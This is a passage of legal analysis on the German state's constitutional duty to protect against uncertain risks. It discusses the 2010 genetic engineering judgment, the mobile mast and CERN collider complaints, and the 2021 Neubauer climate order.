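The judgment allows parliament to assume a "basic risk" (*Basisrisiko*) in the technology itself. Kluth (2012), in a critical study that the association InnoPlanta commissioned, took up the lack of empirical proof for this assumption. The criticism has some force, because if parliament needs no proof to assume a risk, an opponent of the rules will find it very hard to show that the risk is absent, and the rules could outlive the uncertainty that justified them. But requiring proof would make precaution impossible where it is most useful, since the first convincing evidence of an irreversible harm may be the harm itself. The duty to revise the rules as experience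 with the crops accumulates is a better safeguard than a requirement of proof.

The Court also held that, under the Act, authorities may not demand absolutely certain precautions if this would in effect ban plants approved for sale. They may demand only what is necessary and reasonable in each case. Parliament had decided that Germany would use genetic engineering, and the duty of precaution had to be compatible with that decision.

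### Being allowed to act and being obliged to act

In answer to Saxony-Anhalt's challenge, the Court held in 2010 that parliament was allowed to make the strict rules on modified crops. It did not have to decide whether parliament could have chosen milder ones. The judgment's second headnote gives the legislature "a particular duty of care" in view of the unsettled science, together with the mandate of Article 20a to protect the natural foundations of life, but the Court did not hold that these duties required the strict rules.

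One chapter of Murswiek's study discusses what the constitution obliges the state to protect, and the next discusses how far the state may go. Parliament is free to choose within those limits.

Suppose scientists suspect, but cannot show, that a modified rapeseed causes a serious allergy in people who live near the fields. If parliament requires a wide strip of bare land around each field and a seed company sues over the expense, the company will probably lose, because parliament may act before the science is settled. If parliament requires only a narrow strip and a resident sues for more protection, the resident will probably lose too, because it is hard to prove that a measure is completely inadequate against a harm that nobody has established. The same scientific uncertainty helps parliament in both cases.

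The duty of care narrows this freedom a little. A parliament that refused to consider serious indications of irreversible harm could hardly claim to have been careful. The Court defined the obligation to consider such indications more clearly in the Neubauer order of 2021. Having to consider a risk is still much less than having to prohibit it, and in 2010 the Court accepted that parliament had relaxed one of the rules. Since 2008 a grower could skip certain precautions if the neighbour agreed in writing or did not answer an enquiry within a month. But this exception covered only the neighbour's economic interests, so it does not show how far parliament could have lowered the protection of health.

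The Kassel judges had gone beyond both claims by requiring parliament to decide and prohibiting the technology until it did. The Federal Constitutional Court did not have to rule on this in 2010, because the Genetic Engineering Act had been in force for two decades. Since few have followed the Kassel order, a company with a new technology can normally start under the general law, and parliament can impose special rules later without first proving harm. People who want those rules before parliament is willing to make them have to rely on the duty to protect, and they need to show more than an open scientific question.

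## Mobile phone masts and the CERN collider: how much evidence a feared harm needs

In the disputes over reactors and nerve gas, everyone accepted that plutonium and sarin can kill, so the parties argued about whether operators could control them. People who feared mobile phone masts or a particle collider first had to persuade judges that a danger existed. Chambers of the Federal Constitutional Court refused their complaints in 2002 and 2010, and the 2010 order sets out in some detail what a complainant must present.

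### Masts and missing findings

A federal ordinance limits the strength of the electromagnetic fields around mobile phone masts. Strong fields can harm people by heating body tissue. Opponents of the masts feared that much weaker fields, within the limits, also make people ill in a way science had not yet explained. A resident complained to the Court that the state had failed to tighten the limits.

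On 28 February 2002 a chamber of the First Senate refused the complaint (1 BvR 1676/01). According to Strahlentelex, a German newsletter on radiation, the chamber held that the state need not tighten the limits as long as there are no reliable findings of harm, and that it has no duty to take precautions against purely hypothetical dangers. People living near a reactor could demand more because, under the Wyhl judgment, the Atomic Energy Act required action on mere suspicion of harm. That Act did not help people living near a mast.

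In January 2002 the federal government told the Bundestag that its radiation protection commission had reviewed the research in 2001 and found that the exposure limits protect people sufficiently against *proven* dangers to health. The government nevertheless committed itself to the precautionary principle for electromagnetic fields, which was more than the Constitutional Court chamber later required.

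As in the nuclear cases, the judges left lawmakers and authorities to assess the unsettled science. In its 2010 order, the court added that authorities bear a heightened responsibility when they act on uncertain forecasts, and must gather information as broadly as possible.

Reliable findings can be missing because nobody has done the research, or because many studies have found nothing consistent. A technology assessment for the Bundestag found in 2003 that more than 20,000 publications had not produced a clear answer on the risks of mobile phones. The lack of a clear answer after so much research is some evidence that any effect is small or rare. If nobody had studied the masts, the lack of findings would have shown nothing, and a resident could hardly have paid for the research. The chamber's rule is therefore easier to defend for masts than for a technology so new that few studies exist.

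In a later case published in Gesetze Bayern (2022), Bavaria's online collection of laws and rulings, someone with four antennas pointing at a flat argued that almost 20 years of intensive research had made the 2002 order out of date. That research helps the argument only if it found reliable evidence of harm, and would otherwise strengthen the state's position.

### What the complainant wanted Germany to do

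The second complaint concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, run by CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research. The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010, order of 18 February, 2 BvR 2502/08). The collider would send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel at almost the speed of light and make them collide. CERN had started it at an energy of about 2 trillion electronvolts and planned to go up to 14 trillion.

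According to one theory of gravity that physicists were discussing, such collisions might create miniature black holes, which consist of extremely compressed matter. Under certain conditions, a black hole pulls in the matter around it and grows. The complainant thought that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left.

CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, so she sued Germany, then one of 20 members. She wanted the government to push for a decision in CERN's Council to limit the energy to a level that older accelerators had already used without harm. The limit was to last at least until somebody had empirically refuted her warning. This condition was hard to meet because the most direct way to refute the warning was to run the collider at full energy.

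The administrative court in Cologne and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected her urgent application in 2008. They found the danger not probable enough and saw no sign that the government had ignored a relevant scenario. When she turned to the Constitutional Court, the chamber accepted that she did not have to wait for the main proceedings to end, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before then.

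### The safety reports

CERN had published safety reports in 2003 and 2008. In the later one, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues examined several hypothetical products of the collider, including microscopic black holes and "strangelets" (lumps of an exotic kind of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself). They found no risk. On black holes, the safety case that the chamber summarised had several layers:

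1. It was uncertain whether the collider would produce any black holes at all.
2. If it did, they would evaporate at once, as the physicist Stephen Hawking had predicted.
3. If Hawking was wrong and they were stable, they would still do no harm, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere.
4. White dwarfs and neutron stars, two very dense kinds of star, could not exist if such black holes were able to destroy them.

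The third layer rests on an estimate by the KIT, a research university in Karlsruhe, that it would take about a million LHC experiments to match the number of collisions that have occurred naturally on Earth over several billion years.

The comparison with cosmic rays leaves a gap. They hit the atmosphere so fast that whatever they create is likely to fly on through the planet, while something created in a head-on collision in a machine could be slow enough to stay. Dense stars help to close the gap, since they would catch even fast black holes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a detailed version of this argument by the physicists Giddings and Mangano. Either the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or they would have destroyed white dwarfs long before those stars reached the ages that astronomers observe.

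### Why the chamber refused the case

The chamber began with a standard that sounds favourable to the complainant. It repeated that the tolerated probability falls as the possible harm grows. For harm on an apocalyptic scale, it held that the state of science and technology must practically exclude the possibility of a scientific project causing it. In Kalkar the Court had taken this standard from the Atomic Energy Act. No such act covered the collider, so the chamber in effect read the standard into the Basic Law, at least for harm of this size. This was a large step for three justices who may only apply settled doctrine. The standard did not decide the case, so a later court could treat it as a passing remark.

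The chamber then explained which doubts count. Together with the mast order, its explanation gives roughly the following scheme.

| Evidence | Ordinary harm to health | Catastrophic or apocalyptic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable findings of danger | The state must protect people | The state must protect people |
| An intelligible account of the harm that scientists are discussing or that experts cannot fully exclude | The state must follow the research but need not tighten the rules | The state must take suitable precautions, or stop if it takes part in the activity |
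| A warning without a coherent account | Residual risk | Residual risk |

The complainant needed only to give an intelligible account that experts could not dismiss. Because Germany takes part in CERN, such an account might have obliged the government to oppose the experiments. The chamber found that she had not given one. AFP's report on the order, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), translates the finding as a failure "to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

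The complainant could not rely on general distrust of accepted science. The chamber held that to raise reasonable doubt, a complainant must at least engage with attempts to refute the warning, and in a field as theoretically advanced as physics, must do so at an adequate technical level. She had attacked a theorem that the collider's safety did not depend on. She had also raised ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined.

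Her argument was also circular, because she offered the disaster she said the experiments might cause as proof that they were dangerous. The chamber feared that if this were enough, people could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. She also could not meet her burden by demanding that the state refute her. Most of the scientists who had studied the question rejected the assumptions behind the feared scenario, and even the minority claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models.

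The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from any of this. Even when someone feared the end of the Earth, the chamber required an at least hypothetically conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster. It distinguished Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich, where the deadly radioactivity undoubtedly existed and the parties disputed whether engineers could contain it.

The chamber did not decide whether Germany's duty to protect extends to dangers from an international organisation to which it belongs.

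### The later ruling in Münster

The woman continued her case in the administrative courts, and in October 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster ruled against her again. AFP's report, *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), quotes the judges as finding "no evidence to doubt the correctness" of CERN's safety reports. Pappas, in *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, adds that the court relied on both the 2003 and the 2008 report, and that a Swiss court had also turned her down.

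The Constitutional Court had objected mainly to the form of her argument, while the Münster judges examined the evidence and found nothing to contradict the reports. By then the collider had run for about two years without incident, which was reassuring, but a black hole that needed up to five years to destroy the planet might not have been noticeable after two.

An American judge had dismissed a similar case in 2010. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the plaintiffs, a retired nuclear safety officer and a Spanish journalist, had not shown a "credible threat of harm". The judge also held that they had sued the wrong party, since the United States does not control the collider.

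### Does the requirement contradict Kalkar?

A court cannot compare a probability with a threshold until it has some reason to think that the activity makes the harm more likely. It can therefore reject a complaint about the worst possible harm for lack of evidence, even if greater harm lowers the tolerated probability and the end of the world should lower it almost to nothing. Ord and colleagues, who criticise the collider's safety case, use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to happen. Keeping hold of the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two fears cancel out.

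A complainant must therefore first give a coherent account of how the feared harm could happen, and only then does Kalkar's rule apply. Suppose a company wants to store hydrogen in an old salt mine under a town. One resident objects that nobody has proved the mine will not collapse. Another has read that hydrogen might weaken this kind of salt, and points out that the company's geologists, who reject the idea, tested only salt without cracks. A court could apply Kalkar's rule only to the second objection. Because a collapse would endanger a whole town, even a small probability might then oblige the state to act.

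Without an entry condition, the person who described the biggest disaster would always win. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", the philosophers' term for the worry that a sufficiently terrible threat can justify any demand, however unlikely the threat is. The paper also points out that experts often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. The chamber's requirement is compatible with that, since the chamber asked the complainant for an explanation, not a probability.

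It is harder to settle how high the entry condition should be, and the order is inconsistent about it. One of its requirements, a hypothetically conceivable connection, is very low. The complainant arguably met it, because physicists had discussed the possible creation of black holes, and black holes absorb matter. Another requirement, engaging with the opposing view at an adequate technical level, is much higher. A person without a physics degree may need an expert to meet it, and the chamber refused this complainant legal aid.

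Courts can fairly ask even a layperson to respond to the opposing arguments to some extent, since a layperson can at least explain why the survival of white dwarfs does not settle the matter. But if judges asked for published theories and the support of recognised experts, they would be judging the strength of the evidence, and at that stage the size of the harm ought to count in the complainant's favour. Kalkar's rule would be of little use if courts applied it only to people who had already persuaded most of the profession.

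The contrast with the nuclear cases creates a similar difficulty. People usually disagree about whether a new technology is dangerous at all, so a rule that applied only to undisputed hazards would give the least protection where the least is known. The order avoids this result only if courts take seriously its statement that, for catastrophic harm, a possibility that experts cannot fully exclude is enough.

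### What if the safety analysis is wrong?

There is a more sophisticated way to doubt the collider than the complainant's, and Ord and colleagues published its best-known statement in October 2008. They do not claim to know how the collider might destroy the Earth. Their point is that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is:

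P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is seriously flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. This correction can make up almost all of the estimate when the risk is tiny, but it hardly matters for everyday risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

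Flawed arguments are common enough to worry about. *Probing the Improbable* cites an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left one reaction out of their model.

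A collider safety report had also contained a flaw. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed.

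Ord and colleagues calculated an acceptable risk for the LHC from an acceptable loss. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as the final assessment.

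*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to lawsuits. Physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once mentioned a figure of less than 1 in 10^40. Nobody needs to fear a risk that small, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind the figure is far larger, so the figure is a poor guide to how safe people are.

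One reply is that several independent arguments are unlikely to all fail. If three such arguments each have a one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept this and praise the black hole analysis for its layers of argument. They would still want to know how independent the layers are, since several of them use the same theory of gravity.

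Another reply concerns the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, for which nobody has a good estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument about cosmic rays, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, a lower limit than the original. If the safety argument fails but there is still no plausible mechanism for disaster, the remaining probability may be far below 0.15 per cent, and anyone who assumes a higher figure also needs an argument for it.

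The chamber did not discuss *Probing the Improbable*, but it accepted the paper's premise. Like the Court in Kalkar, it treated all scientific knowledge as provisional and counted the remaining uncertainty as residual risk. This is a convincing reason for refusing to stop the collider, because any safety analysis could be wrong, including those for bridges and medicines. But Ord and colleagues mostly asked for the analysis to be checked again, and the chamber's reasoning is less convincing as grounds for not doing that.

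The order supports such a check because it requires the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk. The complainant had objected that the government simply adopted the majority view without examining it. The chamber answered that this did not show a constitutional breach and that the assessment was up to the executive. Yet four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, had also co-written the main analysis of black holes. This does not make either document wrong, but the chamber could have asked whether anyone independent of CERN had checked the calculations before the government relied on them. Courts had similarly annulled nuclear licences because an authority had not investigated enough.

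## Neubauer and the climate law: what the 2021 order changed in the duty to protect

On 24 March 2021, in the Neubauer order (BVerfGE 157, 30) on Germany's climate law, the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court held that the duty to protect covers harm from climate change, even though almost everyone on Earth contributes to the warming, Germany emits only about 2 per cent of the world total, and much of the harm lies decades ahead. The woman who feared the CERN collider had lost because she could not explain how it would cause harm, but here neither the complainants nor the federal government doubted the basic science of global warming. The court found no breach of the duty, and the complainants won on a different ground.

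### Four complaints against one law

Eleven people from Germany and two environmental associations filed the earliest complaint in 2018, before Germany had a climate statute, and adapted the complaint after parliament passed one. Ten German minors filed another. Nine people from German islands and the coast, most of them teenagers or young adults, also filed one, some because they feared losing a family farm or hotel. The remaining complaint came from twelve people in Bangladesh and three in Nepal, two countries particularly exposed to the effects of warming.

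The Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 adopted the target of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is to keep the world well under 2 °C warmer than it was before industrialisation, and if possible no more than 1.5 °C warmer. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set annual emission limits until then for sectors such as transport. It also referred to Germany's commitment to become climate neutral by 2050, which means adding no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. The federal government was to set the annual limits for the years after 2030 by ordinance in 2025.

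The complainants thought these cuts far too slow and relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life, health and property. The eight justices decided unanimously. They rejected the complaint from Bangladesh and Nepal but held that the Act violated the fundamental rights of the individual complainants in Germany because it lacked adequate rules for reducing emissions from 2031 onwards. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to add them, and the existing targets stayed in force. It amended the Act in August 2021, as Mosbacher notes.

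The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), reports that the Court could not find a violation of the duty to protect, but that the provisions "do violate the freedoms of the complainants". This contradicts some summaries, which say the Court found that the state had protected its citizens too little.

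### A duty that looks ahead

Complainants can challenge a law only if it affects them presently. To decide whether a future harm, such as a flood in 2060, could meet this requirement, the Court relied on Kalkar, where it had held that the state must prevent dangers to fundamental rights from arising. Rules that become dangerous only over time can therefore violate the Basic Law today, especially if nobody can correct the course of events later. For example, people can hardly remove carbon dioxide (CO2) from the atmosphere once it is there. If a teenager waited for the flood before suing, the court might order measures that parliament could no longer carry out.

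The complaints were admissible even though climate change affects practically everyone, because a law must affect complainants individually but need not affect them more than other people.

The Court added that the duty to protect life and health can also oblige the state to protect future generations, especially when irreversible processes are involved. This duty to future generations is purely objective: it binds the state but gives nobody a legal claim. The 1975 abortion ruling had left open whether an unborn child holds fundamental rights, but in Neubauer the Court held that future people not yet conceived do not. The minors in the case could therefore sue only because they might live to see the damage themselves.

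Suppose a company wants to bury waste in containers that will certainly hold for 150 years and then leak. Nobody alive today could bring a constitutional complaint, because the leak will not hurt them. The state would still have an objective duty to consider the people who will live there later, and a Land government could in principle ask the Court for an abstract review of a law that ignored them. Enforcing an objective duty therefore depends on politicians being willing to act, and future generations cannot vote to encourage them.

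In 1975 the Court had spoken mainly of protecting life from unlawful interference by other people. In 2021 it held that the state must protect people from environmental damage regardless of who or what causes it. This matters for climate change because the immediate threat is a heat wave or a storm, and most of the emissions behind it are legal.

Mosbacher objects that the Court hardly explained why a danger exists *today* if the consequences are distant and their extent is uncertain. The Court pointed only to the size and irreversibility of the risks. It could easily have said more, because Kalkar already allowed a lower probability to suffice when the harm is graver, and the probability of serious climate damage is not low. The omission leaves the border between danger and risk precaution as vague as before, and people who fear a less thoroughly studied harm would have needed a clearer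 answer.

### The argument that others emit too

Even if Germany stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the planet would keep warming. The state could therefore argue that its climate law protects nobody and that it cannot owe people protection it is unable to provide.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument. The duty to protect still applies, but its content changes because no country can stop climate change alone. Germany must work for an international solution, for example through negotiations, treaties and organisations, and must reduce its own emissions. The CERN chamber had left open whether the duty covers dangers from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. The Senate did not settle that point, but it made clear that the international character of a problem does not excuse inaction.

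The Court explained more fully why a state cannot excuse inaction by pointing to other countries' emissions when it discussed Article 20a, the provision on the natural foundations of life. If fifty countries each emit 2 per cent of the total, each can truthfully say that its own share makes little difference, even though together they produce all of it. The Court also reasoned that cooperation depends on trust. The Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own measures, so governments will make an effort only if they believe that others will too. A country that pointed to its neighbours' emissions would give them a reason to do the same. The Court cited similar conclusions by courts in the Netherlands and New Zealand.

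This argument is persuasive as long as countries are making a joint effort. It is weaker for a country that makes expensive cuts after all the others have given up, because those cuts neither stop the warming nor preserve any trust. Yet the Court held that Germany would have to continue even without an international agreement, while looking for ways to make its efforts more effective.

In *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate*, a commentary for international lawyers, Aust (2022) regards this constitutional duty to cooperate as one of the order's main innovations. He asks whether it might extend to other global problems, such as nuclear security, migration or pandemics, where national solutions are always second best. He thinks one could plausibly argue that it does, but warns against sweeping conclusions because the Court tied the duty closely to Article 20a.

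His caution is sensible, but the Court did not rely on Article 20a alone. In its discussion of the right to life, it derived the same obligation to seek international solutions from Article 2(2), which is not limited to the environment. The Court mentioned only the risks of climate change there, but its reasoning seems to apply to a pandemic too, since Germany cannot stop one alone either.

### Why the climate law passed the test

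The Court then applied its usual three-part test. Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate statute, so it had taken some measures.

The Court held that a strategy would be manifestly unsuitable if it reduced emissions without aiming for climate neutrality. This is because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. A country that cut its emissions from 700 million tonnes a year to 100 million and then stopped cutting would have reduced them by 86 per cent, but it would still add 10 billion tonnes every century. It would keep contributing to warming until it reached net zero.

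A target for a single year would not be enough either. A government could meet a 55 per cent target for 2030 by cutting emissions steadily for ten years, or by emitting as before for nine and closing half its power stations in the tenth, but the second path would put far more CO2 into the atmosphere. The German Act required continuous reductions and set annual amounts, so the Court considered its method suitable in principle.

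Letting climate change run its course and only adapting to it, for instance by building higher dykes, would have been completely inadequate. The Act did more than that, so the complainants had to show that it still fell significantly short of the protection Article 2(2) requires. They made three arguments for this.

The complainants argued that the Paris target was too weak and that Germany had to aim for 1.5 °C. Their best evidence was a 2018 special report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had previously rated the risk of tipping points, at which a large system such as an ice sheet changes irreversibly, as high at 4 °C of warming, and now rated it as high at 2.5 °C. The Court took this finding seriously but noted that the report compared the consequences of 1.5 and 2 °C without claiming that any limit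 was necessary. How much warming a society should accept is a value judgement, and given the scientific uncertainty the Court left it to parliament.

The complainants also argued that the 55 per cent cut would not meet even the Paris target. The Court largely agreed about the facts. The government had chosen the figure in 2010, presumably with a limit of 2 °C in mind, and parliament had kept it after the Paris Agreement set a stricter one. But the Court held that protecting the climate and protecting human health are different tasks. People can adapt to some effects of warming. Planners can keep corridors open to bring fresh air into hot cities, towns can avoid building beside rivers, and homeowners can fit valves that stop flood water from coming up through the drains. The Court therefore did not find it evident that warming of 2 °C would leave people in Germany with too little protection.

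The complainants pointed out that the government's measures would miss the 55 per cent target. Two studies for federal authorities predicted cuts of 51 and 52.2 per cent. The Court replied that the government still had time to correct this before 2030 and that the Act required it to do so.

The reasoning about adaptation is the weakest part of the order. Fresh-air corridors save lives in a heat wave, but they do not protect anyone from a rise in sea level of several metres caused by the loss of an ice sheet, a possibility the Court had just described. The Court also did not ask which adaptation measures Germany was carrying out. It required only that such measures be conceivable, which is a lenient test of whether a law protects people. Mosbacher similarly objects that adaptation cannot be as suitable a means of protection as avoiding the damage, because it only softens damage that has already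 occurred.

### The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal

The Federal Constitutional Court considered it conceivable that Germany owes a duty to protect people abroad whom its emissions harm, but it left the question open. It held that such a duty would in any case differ in content from the duty owed to people in Germany. Germany can reduce its emissions, which benefits people everywhere, but it has no authority to build flood defences in Bangladesh or relocate villages in Nepal.

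The Court concluded that it could not apply the last part of its test to these complainants, because whether protection falls significantly short depends on both emission cuts and adaptation, and Germany controls only the cuts. Germany would have to pass only the rest of the test, which it did.

The conclusion does not really follow. If a state has only one means of protecting somebody, that is a reason to look more closely at how the state uses it. Aust reports that critics accused the Court of treating people differently depending on where they live. He adds that the Court acknowledged a political responsibility, and possibly one under international law, to help poorer countries adapt. The Paris Agreement expects rich states to help pay for this, but that does not give someone in Bangladesh a claim under the Basic Law.

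### Taking account of uncertain warnings

Article 20a obliges the state to protect the climate, alongside its duty to protect life. Some lawyers had regarded the article as little more than a statement of good intentions. The Court held that judges can review whether parliament complies with it, because politicians think in election cycles and the people most affected cannot yet vote.

To review the Act, the Court had to convert a temperature limit into an amount of CO2. Warming rises roughly in line with the total CO2 people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a remaining global CO2 budget. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body that advises the government, had used the IPCC's figures to calculate Germany's share of that budget by population. The table compares this share with what the Act allowed.

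| Quantity | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| German CO2 budget from 2020, for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75 °C | 6.7 |
| Emissions of all greenhouse gases allowed by the Act until 2030 | About 7 |
| The part of these that is CO2 (about 88 per cent) | A little over 6 |
| CO2 budget left after 2030 | Less than 1 |

The remainder would barely last another year, but the figures are uncertain. The IPCC put the global budget from 2018 at 420 gigatonnes for a 67 per cent chance of keeping to 1.5 °C, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change this by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Sharing the budget by population is only one of several possible methods, and Article 20a prescribes none of them.

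The government considered the figures too uncertain to draw conclusions from. The Court disagreed, because the special duty of care covers even indications of serious or irreversible harm, if they are sufficiently reliable. It cited its 2010 judgment on genetic engineering and the United Nations climate convention, under which states should not postpone precautions because full certainty is lacking. It also observed that the true budget could just as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger, so the uncertainty did not support the government's position.

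An indication can be reliable even if scientists have not proved that the harm will occur. The Court trusted the IPCC because the panel evaluates research extensively, checks its own assessments and states how confident it is in each. A single alarming article would presumably not meet this standard. The order does not explain what would happen in a field without a comparable body, where the warnings might come from a few researchers who disagree with one another.

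The duty also requires rather little. The Court found no violation because the Act would use up most of the estimated budget by 2030 but not exceed it, and because a small excess would not have mattered given the uncertainty. It also rejected, at least in this case, the complainants' argument that parliament had a separate obligation to investigate the facts and give reasons. This makes the duty of care difficult to enforce, because if parliament need not explain itself, a court can only guess from the law whether anybody considered the warning.

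The Court was stricter about later discoveries. Citing Kalkar, it held that Article 20a permanently obliges parliament to adapt environmental law to the latest science, and that the Court can review whether it does. New findings might require parliament to adopt a stricter temperature goal. If parliament wants a weaker one, it must justify the change, unless new research shows that warming does less damage than scientists now fear. In Kalkar, the duty to revise the law had depended mostly on politicians' judgement and had not favoured stricter rules over weaker ones.

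### The ground on which the complainants won

The complainants won because the Act threatened their future freedom. If Germany used up most of its emissions budget by 2030, Article 20a would later force the state to restrict driving, heating, building and almost everything else abruptly. The Court treated the emissions allowed today as similar in effect to an interference with that freedom, and it held that parliament must spread the burden fairly over time. This argument concerns restrictions the state itself will impose, while the duty to protect concerns floods and heat waves. It relies on fundamental rights as defensive rights, so the Court could apply the stricter proportionality test. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument because German restrictions will never apply to them.

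The Court also held that parliament must set the annual emission amounts after 2030 itself, or at least lay down the criteria for them. In Kalkar it had let parliament leave the level of reactor safety to the executive, but it did not accept this for the climate. A licensing authority has to apply the latest knowledge to an existing technology, whereas the emission amounts are meant to make companies develop new ones. Companies need a public and dependable plan to do this, and the Court thought that only the legislative process provides the necessary open debate.

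### Did the order tighten the duty to protect?

The requirement of climate neutrality is the best evidence of a stricter duty. Earlier rulings had left unclear where the required goal comes from when no statute supplies one. The Climate Change Act already contained the goal of neutrality, but the Court held that any strategy without it would be manifestly unsuitable. This minimum requirement rests on the physics of the atmosphere, so parliament cannot escape it by deleting the goal from the Act.

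The same reasoning could apply, for example, to a chemical that never breaks down and is seeping into a town's groundwater. A law that halves the leak only delays the day when the water becomes undrinkable. A court could require the law to aim to stop the leak completely and leave the choice of means to parliament. This works only if scientists know what it takes to stop the harm, and it does not settle how quickly the state must act. In Neubauer the Court was satisfied as long as parliament continued to aim for neutrality "in the foreseeable future", which could mean many different dates.

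The court also gave irreversibility more weight than before. Because the damage would be irreversible, the complainants could sue decades before most of it occurred, and the state's duty towards future generations is stronger. Governments can no longer defend a weak law on the ground that other countries cause most of the problem. These changes make it easier to establish that the state has a duty to protect.

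The 2021 order did not make it easier to show that the state's protection is too weak. Calliess and Täuber call the order a turning point in environmental constitutional law, but they write that the claim based on the duty to protect failed once again because the Court reviewed it with great restraint and did not consistently apply the prohibition of insufficient protection. Mosbacher likewise concludes that the Court kept to its restrictive approach.

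A comparison with the Court's earlier standards supports them. When discussing whether people have a right to a minimum ecological standard of living, the Senate quoted the CERN chamber's reference to harm "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions" and accepted that the state must protect people from environmental damage on that scale. The chamber had required that such harm be practically excluded on the scientific evidence, but the Senate was satisfied that it seemed possible for Germany, with the necessary efforts, to help prevent catastrophic conditions. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a government can refuse to license a reactor but cannot end all emissions immediately. Even so, the Senate did not use the Kalkar standard of practical exclusion to decide what the state owed people who are afraid of climate change.

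Most scholars in this debate disagree about whether the Court should have tightened the duty, and few claim that it did. Mosbacher comes closest, writing that the Court strengthened the duty to protect by combining it with Article 20a and should then also have reviewed the Act more strictly. He cites Jörg Berkemann and Christian Calliess as critics of the restrained test, and Felix Ekardt and Franziska Heß as further scholars who reject the finding of no breach. Andreas Buser had already argued in 2020 that courts should apply the prohibition of insufficient protection to climate policy because life is at stake and individuals can do little to protect themselves.

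Mosbacher also explains how a stricter review might have worked. The Court would have taken the national CO2 budget as the required goal and asked whether tougher cuts were suitable, necessary and proportionate. It would then have weighed the lives at risk against the freedom of energy companies, farmers and drivers. The Court expected Germany almost certainly to exceed 6.7 gigatonnes after 2030, so it could well have found a breach under this review. Mosbacher rejects the objection that Germany's share is too uncertain to serve as a goal, because the Court made that same share central to its argument about future freedom.

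This answer is not quite fair to the Court. For the argument about freedom, the Court needed to know only that the Act would use up a large part of the budget, whatever the budget's exact size. To find that parliament has protected people too little, a court must also say how much protection would have been enough, which depends on the exact size. Mosbacher is more convincing when he criticises the Court for finding no breach "at present". If tipping points exist, a breach may become evident only when it is too late to correct it, and the Court had relied on this point when it allowed the complainants to sue so early.

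Other scholars accepted the finding of no breach. Mosbacher reports that Christoph Möllers and Nils Weinberg welcomed it because they thought the duty to protect did not fit the case, and that Wahnschaffe and Lücke argued similarly. In their view, the interference the Court examined came from the state, not from private polluters or nature. Mosbacher replies that they confuse two dangers: the state will impose the future restrictions on freedom, but the heat waves will come regardless of those restrictions, and people need protection from them too.

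He is right about this, and the distinction matters outside climate policy because the successful argument is difficult to use anywhere else. Calliess and Täuber show that it requires an obligation under Article 20a, a measurable budget and a statute that already sets out how the state will use that budget. They doubt that it can be applied to public debt or social insurance. They think it fails even for the loss of animal and plant species, which Article 20a covers, if only because Germany has no statute comparable to the Climate Change Act. People who fear other kinds of harm must therefore still rely on the duty to protect, with its lenient test.

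Calliess and Täuber see some hope in that test for cases about the loss of species. In Neubauer the state could point to a binding law with a goal and a path towards it, but for biodiversity Germany has only a non-binding national strategy. They therefore think a court could find a breach of the duty to protect even under restrained review. Complainants would first have to show how the loss of species threatens their own health or property, which is much harder to trace than the link between CO2 and a heat wave.

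## The duty since Neubauer: later climate complaints and the Ramstein judgment of 2025

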